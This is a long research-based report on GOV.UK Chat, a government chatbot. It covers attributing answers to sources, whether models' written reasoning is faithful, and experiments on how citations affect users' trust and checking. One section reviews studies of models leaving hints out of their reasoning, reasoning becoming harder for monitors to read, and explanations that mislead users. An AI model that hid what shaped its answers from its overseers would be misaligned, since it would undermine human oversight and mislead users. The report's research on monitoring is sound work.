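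GDS could still remove passages, but ContextCite needs the probability of a fixed answer, which hosted services often don't provide. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes an alternative for services that return the probabilities of the words they generate. This method needs fewer runs because it concentrates on the passages that look most influential so far.

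If a service returns only text, GDS could ask the same question repeatedly and count how often each answer appears. If Claude receives five sections, asking 20 times with all of them and 20 times with each one missing would take 120 requests. Tracing 500 answers would take 60,000 requests, about four times the number of questions the public had asked by the chatbot's launch. That is feasible for an occasional audit but not for every answer. The audit would measure how often removing a cited page changes the answer, but not whether removing it would have changed the answer a particular citizen is reading.

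*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose which passages to test without sending the chatbot further requests. A small separate model, trained on the chatbot's past prompts and responses, estimates which sentences in a prompt influenced a given sentence in the response. But the paper calls the method observational rather than causal, so GDS would still have to remove the passages to confirm an estimate.

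Of these options, only quotations are easy enough to check on every answer, because software just has to search the section for the quoted words before showing them. GDS doesn't mention verified quotations or removal tests in its published descriptions of GOV.UK Chat.

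## Written reasoning offered as an explanation

GDS can't inspect Claude's internal values, but it could get Claude to write about its answers. A service could show citizens the reasoning a model writes before it answers, or let them ask afterwards why it gave that answer.

### Reasoning before an answer and explanations after it

A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a question before answering it. For the invented grant, it might read: "The page gives 60 days, or 90 for carers. The user hasn't mentioned caring for anyone. So the limit is 60 days." Developers train reasoning models to write text like this at length.

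A model's written reasoning can affect its answer, because the model generates each word from an input that includes everything it has already written. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) compare this text to working memory in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. A long series of steps has to pass through the text, because a model can do only a limited amount of calculation between words. But looking up a deadline takes few steps, so a model can produce "60 days" without writing any reasoning. Any reasoning it does write may therefore leave out something that affected the answer.

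An explanation requested after the answer is more loosely connected to it. The model generates new text from the conversation, and that text need not match the calculation that produced "60 days". If the service doesn't send the retrieved sections again, the model has to explain its use of a page it no longer has. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, calls such explanations "questionably faithful", partly because models may give coherent but misleading reasons that suit the user. The same model can also explain the same answer differently each time, so one explanation is weak evidence of how it reached the answer.

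A government may not have the original reasoning to show. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI gave its customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, while Anthropic offered the full text, a model-written summary, or nothing. Some Anthropic models returned nothing by default. A summary could leave out more of what mattered than the full text.

### Hints that models use but don't mention

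Researchers often test written reasoning by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the reasoning is an incomplete account of what produced the answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the early experiments. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert. These features changed the models' answers, but their reasoning didn't mention them. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning of Claude models by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or rewording it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

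In 2025, Anthropic researchers put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so length wasn't a sign of completeness.

Young repeated the test on 12 open models, using 498 questions and hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer in a written hint. As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its 2025 result, an increase Young attributes partly to more explicit hints. A different grading method raised the overall figure to 82.6%. Because the results depend so much on the method, no single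 percentage can describe how faithful a model's reasoning is.

Models' written reasoning was least likely to mention a hint about their own earlier answer, such as "In a previous conversation, you answered this exact question and selected B." It did so in 35.5% of cases. So if a chatbot repeats "30 days" because it gave that answer before, its reasoning might not mention the earlier answer.

Young also searched for keywords from the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompt asked them only to select an answer, not to explain it, and a short answer has little room to mention a hint. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer could miss an influence that the reasoning mentions.

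Using another model to check the reasoning may not help much. Mittal and Arike (*C²-Faith*, 2026) deleted some of the middle steps from 450 correct step-by-step maths solutions and had three models score the completeness of what remained from 0 to 4. With 70% of the middle steps gone, the average score was still around 3. The models judged only whether the written argument was complete, not whether it matched a model's calculation, and newer models may do better. But a checker that overlooks missing steps in a maths solution could also overlook a missing sentence about carers.

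### How training changes written reasoning

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) investigates what makes written reasoning less useful for monitoring a model. Wang and colleagues measured how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how well they can control what their reasoning contains. Models that predicted text more accurately after their initial training did better without written reasoning, as did models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models could both increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

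Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles further evidence that models that predict text better are also better able to work without written reasoning. The finding about control is less reassuring than OpenAI's results from March 2026, which showed that models had little control over their reasoning and that further training after the initial stage reduced it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) also reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Its researchers work at the AI Security Institute, which belongs to the same department as GDS.

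Developers may be able to reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its reasoning carries more information about its output. The method made reasoning easier to monitor in all three models whose reasoning had become less informative. A government that rents a hosted model would normally depend on the supplier to apply it.

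### Naming a rule and depending on it

Officials often explain a decision by naming the rule behind it. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tested whether the legal verdicts of seven open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, depend on the authority each model names. That authority could be a treaty article, a precedent, an area of law or a contractual obligation.

In the paper's illustrative example, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent. The model has to decide whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It then has to decide whether the same facts violate Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. The verdict should change from "violation" to "no violation". Both prompts require the model to name the authority it relies on.

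| Benchmark | What changed | How often the answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| CaseHOLD (US precedents) | The precedent's name became "Doe v. Roe" | 0% to 21.7% |
| ECHR (human rights) and SCOTUS (US Supreme Court) | The treaty article or area of law | 30.0% to 76.7% |
| ContractNLI (confidentiality agreements) | The contractual obligation | 43.3% to 50.0% |

The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of responses. The prompt told them to name one, so these figures mostly measure how well they followed the instruction.

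Two authorities can rightly yield the same verdict, so an unchanged verdict isn't necessarily a fault. If the facts violate neither article, for example, "no violation" is correct under both. Sadhu and colleagues therefore ran a further test on cases where the correct verdicts differ. The verdict should change in all of these cases, but it changed in only 21.4% to 66.7% of them, depending on the model and benchmark.

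This is the study's best evidence, but it doesn't prove that the models ignored the authority. If the verdict stays the same in these cases, one of the two verdicts is wrong. But a model can take a rule into account and still misapply it. Suppose a model judges each question separately and is right 80% of the time. It will get both right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so its verdict will change in only 68%. Ordinary mistakes could therefore explain the best results. They are less likely to explain the result for Qwen3-8B, which was right on 88.9% of the original human rights questions it answered. By the same calculation, its verdict should have changed about 80% of the time, but it changed 48.1% of the time.

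Some of the changes had nothing to do with the authority. Sadhu and colleagues reworded the question without altering its meaning, testing five models on human rights cases only. This changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts, compared with 31.0% to 58.6% when they swapped the article in those cases. They also tried a placeholder authority with no legal standing. For two of the five models, it changed more of the human rights verdicts than the real alternative did.

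Each comparison used only 30 cases per model. The 31.0% for Qwen3-14B has a 95% confidence interval of 13.8% to 48.3%, so most differences between models could be due to chance. On the human rights cases, the largest model's verdict changed 40.0% of the time, which was not unusual among the models.

The very low figures for CaseHOLD are also the easiest to excuse, because only the precedent's name changed and the text around it may have been enough to identify the right answer. Similarly, a good official would still answer "60 days" if the grant page lost its title but kept the line "Apply within 60 days".

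None of the seven was a frontier model. GDS could try a version of the test on GOV.UK Chat by keeping a citizen's circumstances the same, swapping the grant's rules for those of another scheme with a different correct deadline, and checking whether the answer changes along with the rule it names.

### Reasons that help predict a model's behaviour

An incomplete explanation can still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. If the chatbot explains that the limit is 60 days "because you aren't a carer", the observer should expect it to tell a carer that the limit is 90 days.

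They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who might have heart disease. Other models saw the answer to one case and predicted the answer to the other, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

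If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. Accuracy itself rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

Much of this benefit may come from reasons that any competent model could give for the same answer. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the Claude models' explanations with ones from other companies' models that had given the same answer, the score fell only from 30.2% to 28.0%. The drop appeared in every model family, though, which suggests that models have some knowledge of how they make their own decisions.

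Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predicting models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men, which broke the reasonable-sounding principle it had cited.

Even incomplete reasoning can help the staff who run a chatbot. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitoring a model's reasoning worked better than monitoring only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually more informative. If the reasoning behind a wrong answer includes "the announcement gives 30 days", an engineer has a good reason to check the search results. But the engineer can't rule out the announcement as the cause just because the reasoning never mentions it.

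### The comparison with human officials

People also give reasons that leave out what influenced them. In an experiment described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position had mattered. The experiment closely resembles the hint tests on models. It didn't test officials, but a benefits officer could also decide from habit and then look for a rule that fits.

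It would therefore be unfair to reject a chatbot's reasons just because they may not describe how it reached the answer. The citizen can still check them against the rules, as they could check an officer's reasons. But a service can't justify labelling the text "How the chatbot reached this answer" by pointing out that people tend to rationalise too, because that doesn't make the model's text an accurate record.

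The comparison is also weaker where someone has to be accountable for the reason. An officer who gives a reason can expect a colleague to question it and to ask why the next applicant was treated differently. A chatbot may give a different reason when the citizen asks again, and it's possible that no official has seen either one.

The experiments also don't show whether models rationalise more than officials do. Sadhu and colleagues didn't give their cases to lawyers, so there are no human results to compare with the models'. The comparison would be hard to run, because an officer who has already decided a case will remember it. Testers can give a chatbot the same case hundreds of times in fresh conversations, changing one fact or rule at a time, so a government doesn't have to rely on the chatbot's explanation of what affects its answers.

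## How citations affect trust, and how often people check them

One of the three screens the Government Digital Service uses to introduce GOV.UK Chat in the app reminds people that AI can make mistakes and encourages them to check answers against the linked sources. How much this protects them depends on what they do with the links.

Trust here means how far a person says they believe an answer or a system. Checking means opening or reading a source to test an answer, whether or not the person finds an error. Neither shows that people judge answers well. Someone who gives a correct answer nine out of ten for trust may give a wrong one the same score. A carer who checks "You have 60 days" against the grant page may read only the first half of the line and still leave with the wrong deadline. To measure judgement, researchers have to compare how people treat correct and incorrect answers, which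 most of the studies below didn't do.

### An experiment with real and random links

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether citations raise trust and whether it matters where they lead. In March 2024 they recruited 303 people online. Each person asked ChatGPT ten of their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The software cut the answers to three sentences and randomly showed people no citations, one or five. Each citation was a number in brackets, and hovering over it showed a web page's address. Some people got pages relevant to the answer, which Ding and colleagues call valid citations, while others got random pages from earlier participants' questions.

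Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimated that valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with none, and that trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones.

None of these links, including the valid ones, could be faithful, because the software found them by searching Google for ChatGPT's finished answer. "Valid" means only that a page ranked highly in that search, and Ding and colleagues don't report checking whether the page supported the answer. The extra 0.39 points therefore show how people respond to a link, but not that they recognise an answer's real source.

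Participants held the mouse over a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.77%. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 did this at least once. People shown five citations did so more often (59 of 101) than people shown one (24 of 96), although they also had more citations to pass the mouse over by accident.

People gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues had predicted this from the work of the philosopher Annette Baier, which they read as treating trust as the opposite of monitoring. On this account, people checked because they already had doubts. The correlation doesn't show that the doubts came first, though, because people could check an answer before rating it, and what they saw may also have lowered the rating.

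### Whether a random link beats no link

Ding and colleagues report that citations raised trust even when they were random. Their own figures give this only weak support. In their model, a random citation gets the benefit of being a citation minus the penalty for being random:

0.394 − 0.268 = 0.126

The gap is 0.13 points on a ten-point scale, and the study didn't test whether it differs from zero. It could well be due to chance, because each of the two estimates has a standard error (a measure of how much it might vary by chance) of about 0.09.

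The uncertainty is probably larger than reported, because the analysis treats about 3,000 ratings as if each came from a different person. Each person gave about ten, and someone who rates one answer generously is likely to do the same with the next. The effect of valid citations is more than four times its standard error, so it is more likely to remain statistically significant after correcting for this.

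Ding and colleagues compared answers with no citations to answers with random citations whose address participants had looked at. Average trust was 7.73 without citations and 7.55 with the random ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. This isn't a fair test of random citations in general, since people who look at the address may be more doubtful to begin with.

A better argument for the claim than these statistics is that a random citation looked exactly like a valid one until someone held the mouse over it, and for about nine answers in ten nobody did. In those cases, a random citation should have raised trust as much as a valid one. The few answers that people checked seem unlikely to have lowered the average by 0.27 points, especially as trust in later answers didn't fall after someone had checked a random citation. Part of the gap between random and valid citations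 may come from differences between the two groups of people compared, one of 87 and the other of 110.

### A larger experiment on AI search

Li and Aral (*Human Trust in AI Search*, 2025) ran a much larger experiment in March and April 2024, with 4,927 American adults. The sample broadly matched the population on age, gender and ethnicity, but had too few people over 65. Everyone read answers by Google's AI to the same nine queries, such as "How often do adults need vaccines". One group of 785 saw the answers with clickable links, another group of 814 saw them without links, and four more groups saw other variations. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a seven-point scale, and Li and Aral averaged the five ratings after reversing the one for bias.

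Links raised trust by 0.091 points, about 1.5% of the scale's range, compared with about 4% for valid citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment. When Li and Aral randomly reshuffled the group assignments 500 times, a difference this large appeared in only about 3% of the shuffles, so this small effect is probably real. It was clear for three of the nine queries, on inflation, police oversight and jobs replaced by AI, but not for the other six, including the one on vaccines, which was the closest to something a citizen might ask a government chatbot. Another group read a general explanation of how Google's AI search works, which made no difference to trust on average.

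Adding links raised trust in Google's AI answer about how governments fight inflation, even though the answer was partly wrong. It included measures against deflation and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation".

To test the effect of invalid links, Li and Aral altered one link in each of seven answers, out of nine in total. Five of the altered links were broken, and two led to irrelevant pages. Each person in the group with links saw three of the altered answers. Trust fell by 0.021 points, which could be due to chance, and Li and Aral found no sign that people had noticed the altered links.

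Li and Aral conclude that links create trust even when they are hallucinated, invalid or broken. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that one bad link does little to reduce trust. Any other links in the answer still worked, and a broken link looks like a working one until someone clicks on it. For the irrelevant links alone, the margin of error is about 0.13 points either way, which is more than the whole benefit of adding links, so they could have missed an effect large enough to cancel that benefit.

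### Hovering, clicking and reading

People who saw links in Li and Aral's experiment clicked 0.33 more times per answer and spent about six seconds longer on the page. But the count covers every click on the page, including those on the rating questions. Even if all the extra clicks were on links, people would have opened about one link for every three answers.

Other researchers have measured the use of links more directly. Ouyang and Narechania, who compared nine chatbots, also asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers and recorded their mouse movements. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025), 394 people used a chatbot to write a short essay on a disputed topic, with the sources laid out in one of four ways or hidden. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) covers a month of ordinary browsing by 900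 American adults and reports what they did after Google showed an AI Overview, its AI-written summary above the search results. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people took a six-question quiz with a chatbot's help while a browser extension recorded which other pages they visited.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Answers where the person hovered over a citation | 9.77% |
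| Ouyang and Narechania | Hover and click rates | Under 25% on every chatbot; about 22% (hover) and 12% (click) for ChatGPT |
| He and Liu | Hovers and clicks per person over the whole task | 3.8 to 26.7 hovers; 0.32 to 0.85 clicks |
| Chapekis and colleagues | Visits to a page with an AI Overview that led to a click on a cited source | About 1% |
| Yazan and colleagues | People who visited websites other than AI tools | 82 for all six questions, 63 for none |

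These figures measure different things. Hovering depends heavily on the layout. In He and Liu's experiment, people hovered over sources 26.7 times on average when the sources appeared in full under each answer, but only 3.8 times when they had to expand a list. Clicks were most common with the list, at 0.85 per person, and least common, at 0.32, when hovering brought up a preview. People can easily move the mouse across a large block of sources on the way to something else, so many of the 26.7 hovers may not have been attempts to check anything. GOV.UK Chat runs in a phone app, where there is normally no mouse, so GDS would have to count taps.

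A click is better evidence of interest in the source, but it is also an unreliable measure of checking. He and Liu's previews included a snippet of the source's text, so a person could check a claim without clicking. A citizen may also open the grant page to apply rather than to check the answer, and may not read the relevant passage. None of the figures in the table shows how many people found that passage and compared it with the answer.

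The 1% figure is the best evidence of everyday behaviour, because Chapekis and colleagues recorded people's own searches on their own devices. It may be a little low, because they counted only the first three sources in each overview and collected the overviews in April for searches made in March, so some people may have seen different links. People were also less likely to click on ordinary search results when an overview appeared (8% of visits, against 15% without one) and more likely to end their browsing session (26% against 16%). They may have found what they needed or given up.

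Requiring people to cite sources doesn't necessarily make them open the pages. A second experiment in *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) required 372 essay writers to cite at least four different sources. Clicks on the full sources still averaged less than one per round of conversation in every layout. Participants could drag a citation into their essay without opening the page.

People who rarely click a chatbot's links may still check its answers elsewhere. In Yazan and colleagues' quiz, 82 of the 199 participants consulted websites on every question, but the links in the chatbot's answers made up only 1% of the non-AI pages they visited. A "Web Search" button next to the chatbot helped them check elsewhere. A citizen who doubts GOV.UK Chat might also search the web or phone the department, and a count of clicks on the chatbot's links would miss both.

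The Government Digital Service analysed thousands of user journeys during its pilots and reported that users appreciated being able to double-check answers at the source. Its account of the results gives no figure for how often people opened the links, and people can value the option to check without using it.

### Misplaced trust or saved effort

Ouyang and Narechania suggest that how rarely people check citations reflects misplaced trust. Their participants mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, even with chatbots that gave poor references, and often agreed with an answer without looking at its sources. A participant in Yazan and colleagues' study, who used ChatGPT throughout the day, wrote, "I kind of blindly trust it."

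But not checking can also be a sensible way to save effort. A check is worth making if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* is what the error would cost, and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose that one answer in ten is wrong and a check catches half of the errors. If a missed deadline would cost a citizen a £500 grant, checking is worth £25, which easily justifies a few minutes' reading. If the question is about an office's opening hours and a mistake would cost £1 of the citizen's time, checking is worth 5p.

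Most of the experiments were closer to the second case. Ding and colleagues paid every participant $2 and Li and Aral paid $2.40, so participants lost nothing by believing a wrong answer. The students in Ouyang and Narechania's study answered questions such as why leaves change colour. Low rates of checking in these settings are weak evidence of what someone would do with a visa or a benefit at stake.

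The quiz offers some evidence on both readings. The chatbot was wrong half the time, and participants could earn an extra 10p per question for accuracy, so checking an answer was worth at most about 5p, or 14 seconds of work at the rate Yazan and colleagues paid. Yet 82 people looked at websites for every question, so they can't have been weighing only the money. Checking varied far more from person to person than from question to question. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult other sources. People were also more likely to visit ordinary websites when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, as one would expect if they were saving effort sensibly.

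Participants were no more likely to consult other sources when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. This is only moderate evidence against the idea that people save their effort for the answers that need checking, because Yazan and colleagues deliberately chose plausible errors. For example, the chatbot named French Guiana as the country with the most forest per person, but French Guiana is a French territory.

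Both readings can also be true of the same person. Someone may weigh the effort of checking reasonably but be mistaken about how often the chatbot is wrong or how serious an error would be. For example, if the carer doesn't know that carers have a separate deadline, they have no particular reason to check "60 days" and can't take into account the 30 days they stand to lose.

Researchers could test whether people who skip the sources are sensibly saving effort or trusting the chatbot too much. They could ask people how often they think the chatbot is wrong, then vary the reward for a correct answer, the chatbot's error rate and the effort of checking. People who are sensibly saving effort should check more when more is at stake, when errors are more common, and when the relevant line appears beside the link instead of somewhere on a long page. If people still accept answers at high stakes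 because they greatly underestimate the error rate, their trust is misplaced. Telling some of them the true rate would show whether correcting the belief changes what they do.

GDS could use its own records to compare how often people open the links under answers about deadlines and under answers about opening hours. It would also need to ask a sample of the people who opened a link why they did so, since more people may open the links about deadlines simply because they are ready to apply.

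## Whether sources help people reject wrong answers

Checking a source protects a citizen only if it changes what they do about a wrong answer. Researchers study this as reliance, which means acting on or adopting an answer. Overreliance is relying on a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) follows earlier research in defining reliance as appropriate when people can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

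A simple measure of this compares how often people accept each kind of answer:

gap = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

Suppose people accept 70% of a chatbot's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, and adding links raises both figures to 80%. The gap between them is still zero. If nine in ten answers are right, people end up with more right answers than before, but a carer who is wrongly told "You have 60 days" is also more likely to believe it. Someone who accepted every answer would be right 90% of the time without judging any of them, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* calls mere compliance with the system.

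### Sixteen people thinking aloud

Kim and colleagues ran two studies of reliance in 2024. In the smaller one, 16 people each answered three questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. They agreed with ChatGPT's first reply in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and in nine of the 13 where it was wrong. They were slightly more confident about the wrong answers they accepted (6.15 on a seven-point scale) than about the right ones (5.97).

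Participants then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as a request for sources. Across both rounds, they reached the right answer 11 times when ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and one participant believed its answer until the sources showed the mistake. However, in four of the 30 cases where participants checked sources, they still agreed with a wrong answer.

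### The experiment with 308 people

Kim and colleagues registered the design and analysis plan for the larger study, an experiment, before collecting data. They asked 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a prepared reply from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The reply was right or wrong, with or without an explanation (a paragraph of supporting details), and with or without three clickable sources. Each person saw all eight combinations once. The table shows how often participants' final answers agreed with Theta's.

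| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Gap (percentage points) | −11.0 | −4.6 | +5.2 | +3.0 |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Kim and colleagues found that this difference in the effect of sources was statistically significant. They do not report the 6.2-point rise itself as significant, so the evidence that sources help people accept right answers is weaker.

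GOV.UK Chat's answers usually contain details as well as links, so the last column is the closest match. People accepted 76.9% of wrong answers that came with both an explanation and sources, almost as many as when the answer had neither. The sources still seem to have helped, since people accepted 82.8% of wrong answers that had an explanation but no sources.

The gap starts out negative because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot could answer unaided, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible. Many participants would therefore have given the wrong answer without Theta, yet a measure of agreement counts them as relying on it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a stricter measure, the "switch fraction", which is how often people switch from their own first answer to the AI's. The experiment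 couldn't use it because participants answered only once, after seeing Theta's answer.

The best design also depends on how often the chatbot is right. Theta was right half the time. If it had been right nine times in ten and people had behaved the same way, they would have answered correctly 74% of the time with an explanation and sources, and 69% with sources alone. A service that compared only these overall scores would choose the explanation with sources, even though it led people to accept more wrong answers.

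### Clicks and the quality of the links

Participants clicked on a source in about 26% of the cases where they could. Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked and 45 clicked every time. When no explanation was shown, they clicked about as often when Theta was right (28.2%) as when it was wrong (27.9%).

When Theta was wrong, people who clicked a source rejected its answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't click and 19.5% when there were no sources. Even after opening a source, people accepted nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers. The benefit of clicking may also be smaller than it looks, because people chose whether to click, and those who did may already have been more careful.

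The links were unusually good. Kim and colleagues took them from the search engine Perplexity and found that all were real and relevant and that their information tended to be accurate. When Theta was wrong, its sources therefore tended to contradict it, and 45 participants wrote that they had given a different answer from Theta's when it conflicted with the sources. A government chatbot that wrongly answers "30 days" but links to the current grant page would give people the same chance to notice the mistake. If the chatbot took "30 days" from an old announcement and linked to that instead, the page would confirm the mistake. Kim and colleagues warn that poor links might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

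Two other features of the experiment limit what it shows about live services. Participants earned $3.75 regardless of how well they did, and Kim and colleagues asked them not to search the web themselves. In a study by Yazan and colleagues that allowed web searches, people did nearly all of their checking without using the chatbot's links.

### Evidence on the same screen

People read far more of the evidence when they don't have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with an AI system's verdict of true or false, the system's stated certainty, and two evidence documents that opened with a click on the same screen. Participants could use the verdict or do more research. Some saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and some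 saw no real explanation.

In this study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. They used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. This is a much better result than in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but the evidence may not be the only reason. Every participant had access to it, so there was no comparison group without evidence. Participants also had the easy option of doing more research, whereas Kim and colleagues made people choose an answer. The stated certainty was below 50% for half the claims, which gave participants another reason not to use a verdict.

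Explanations made no significant difference in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking study, but it had too few participants to detect an effect as small as the one in Kim and colleagues' experiment. People who saw an explanation of the verdict used 39.5% of the wrong verdicts, against 35.5% for those who didn't. That 4-point difference is close to the 4.6 points that explanations added in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Warren and colleagues' results also suggest that explanations reduce reading, since participants opened all the evidence in 83% of cases without an explanation and in 55% to 57% with one.

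An explanation does more harm when it replaces the evidence. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to judge 15 AI-generated answers about science news articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw only a second AI's explanation of why the answer was right or wrong. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's average accuracy and acceptance rates and do not appear in the paper itself.

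| What people could consult | Time per correct judgement | Errors caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 74% | 91% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 81% | 84% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 40% | 98% |

Overall accuracy ranged only from 81% to 86% across the groups, because most answers were right and the group with AI explanations accepted nearly everything. That group's failure is visible only when the errors are counted separately. Irons and colleagues excluded people who mostly ignored the material, so the figures describe those who did check.

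### Source icons and errors marked in red

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American chatbot users a screenshot of one answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Some screenshots had source icons, some had a label or percentage for the AI's confidence, some combined sources with confident or doubtful wording, and some had none of these. Because participants could not open the sources, the study is a good test of how merely seeing them affects people.

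People rated right answers at 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones at 3.63, although one of the wrong answers recommended watering a snake plant every day. Answers with source icons scored 3.79, not significantly different from the other versions, and Warren and colleagues don't report that any version helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the differences in trust between the versions disappeared. These results are consistent with Kim and colleagues' if sources help mainly through their content. But the study measured impressions, so it can't show whether icons would change what people do.

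At the other extreme, an interface can point out the error. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) tested citations for claims about a shop's website data, such as the share of visitors who came from email. Each citation opened a panel showing the steps and results behind the number. In one experiment, 90 people rated the accuracy of ten claims, four of them wrong, from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate).

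| | No support | Computer code | Citation panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right claims | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Wrong claims | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

The citation panel had by far the largest gap, but it also marked every wrong claim in red and highlighted the discrepancy. Law and colleagues had planted the errors, so the marking was always correct. A chatbot that could find its own errors this reliably would do better to correct them before answering. The code is more like an ordinary link, because nothing in it was marked. People with the code rated wrong claims much lower than people with no support did, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that unmarked evidence helps. But all the participants did work related to data analysis, and most citizens would get less out of code.

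### How many errors checking would catch

In an example with invented numbers, a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. People check 10% of the answers, whether right or wrong, and catch 80% of the errors in those they check. They therefore check ten of the wrong answers, catch eight, and miss the other 92.

Now suppose people still check 100 answers in total, but sense which ones are doubtful and check 30 of the wrong ones. With the same effort, they catch 24 errors and 76 stand. The number caught is

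100 × share of wrong answers checked × share of those errors caught

so both shares matter equally.

| Wrong answers checked | Errors caught when checking | Caught | Left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 8 | 92 |
| 30 | 80% | 24 | 76 |
| 10 | 37% | About 4 | About 96 |
| 30 | 37% | About 11 | About 89 |

The 37% comes from the people who clicked in Kim and colleagues' experiment, while the 80% is close to the rate for people who saw three paragraphs in Irons and colleagues' study. The evidence that people check wrong answers more often is weaker. Wrong answers didn't get more clicks in Kim and colleagues' experiment, or more of the wider checking that Yazan and colleagues recorded. Ding and colleagues' trust ratings suggest that people may check the answers they doubt, but those aren't necessarily the wrong ones.

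Checking can also lead people to reject right answers. In the first row of the table, people check 90 right answers and ten wrong ones. If they rejected 16% of the right answers, as the group with three paragraphs did, they would reject about 14 right answers while catching eight errors. They might reject fewer right answers from a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time instead of 30%, because they might be less suspicious of it. A false alarm about a deadline may lead only to an unnecessary phone call, whereas a missed error could lose someone the whole grant.

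### What makes a check succeed

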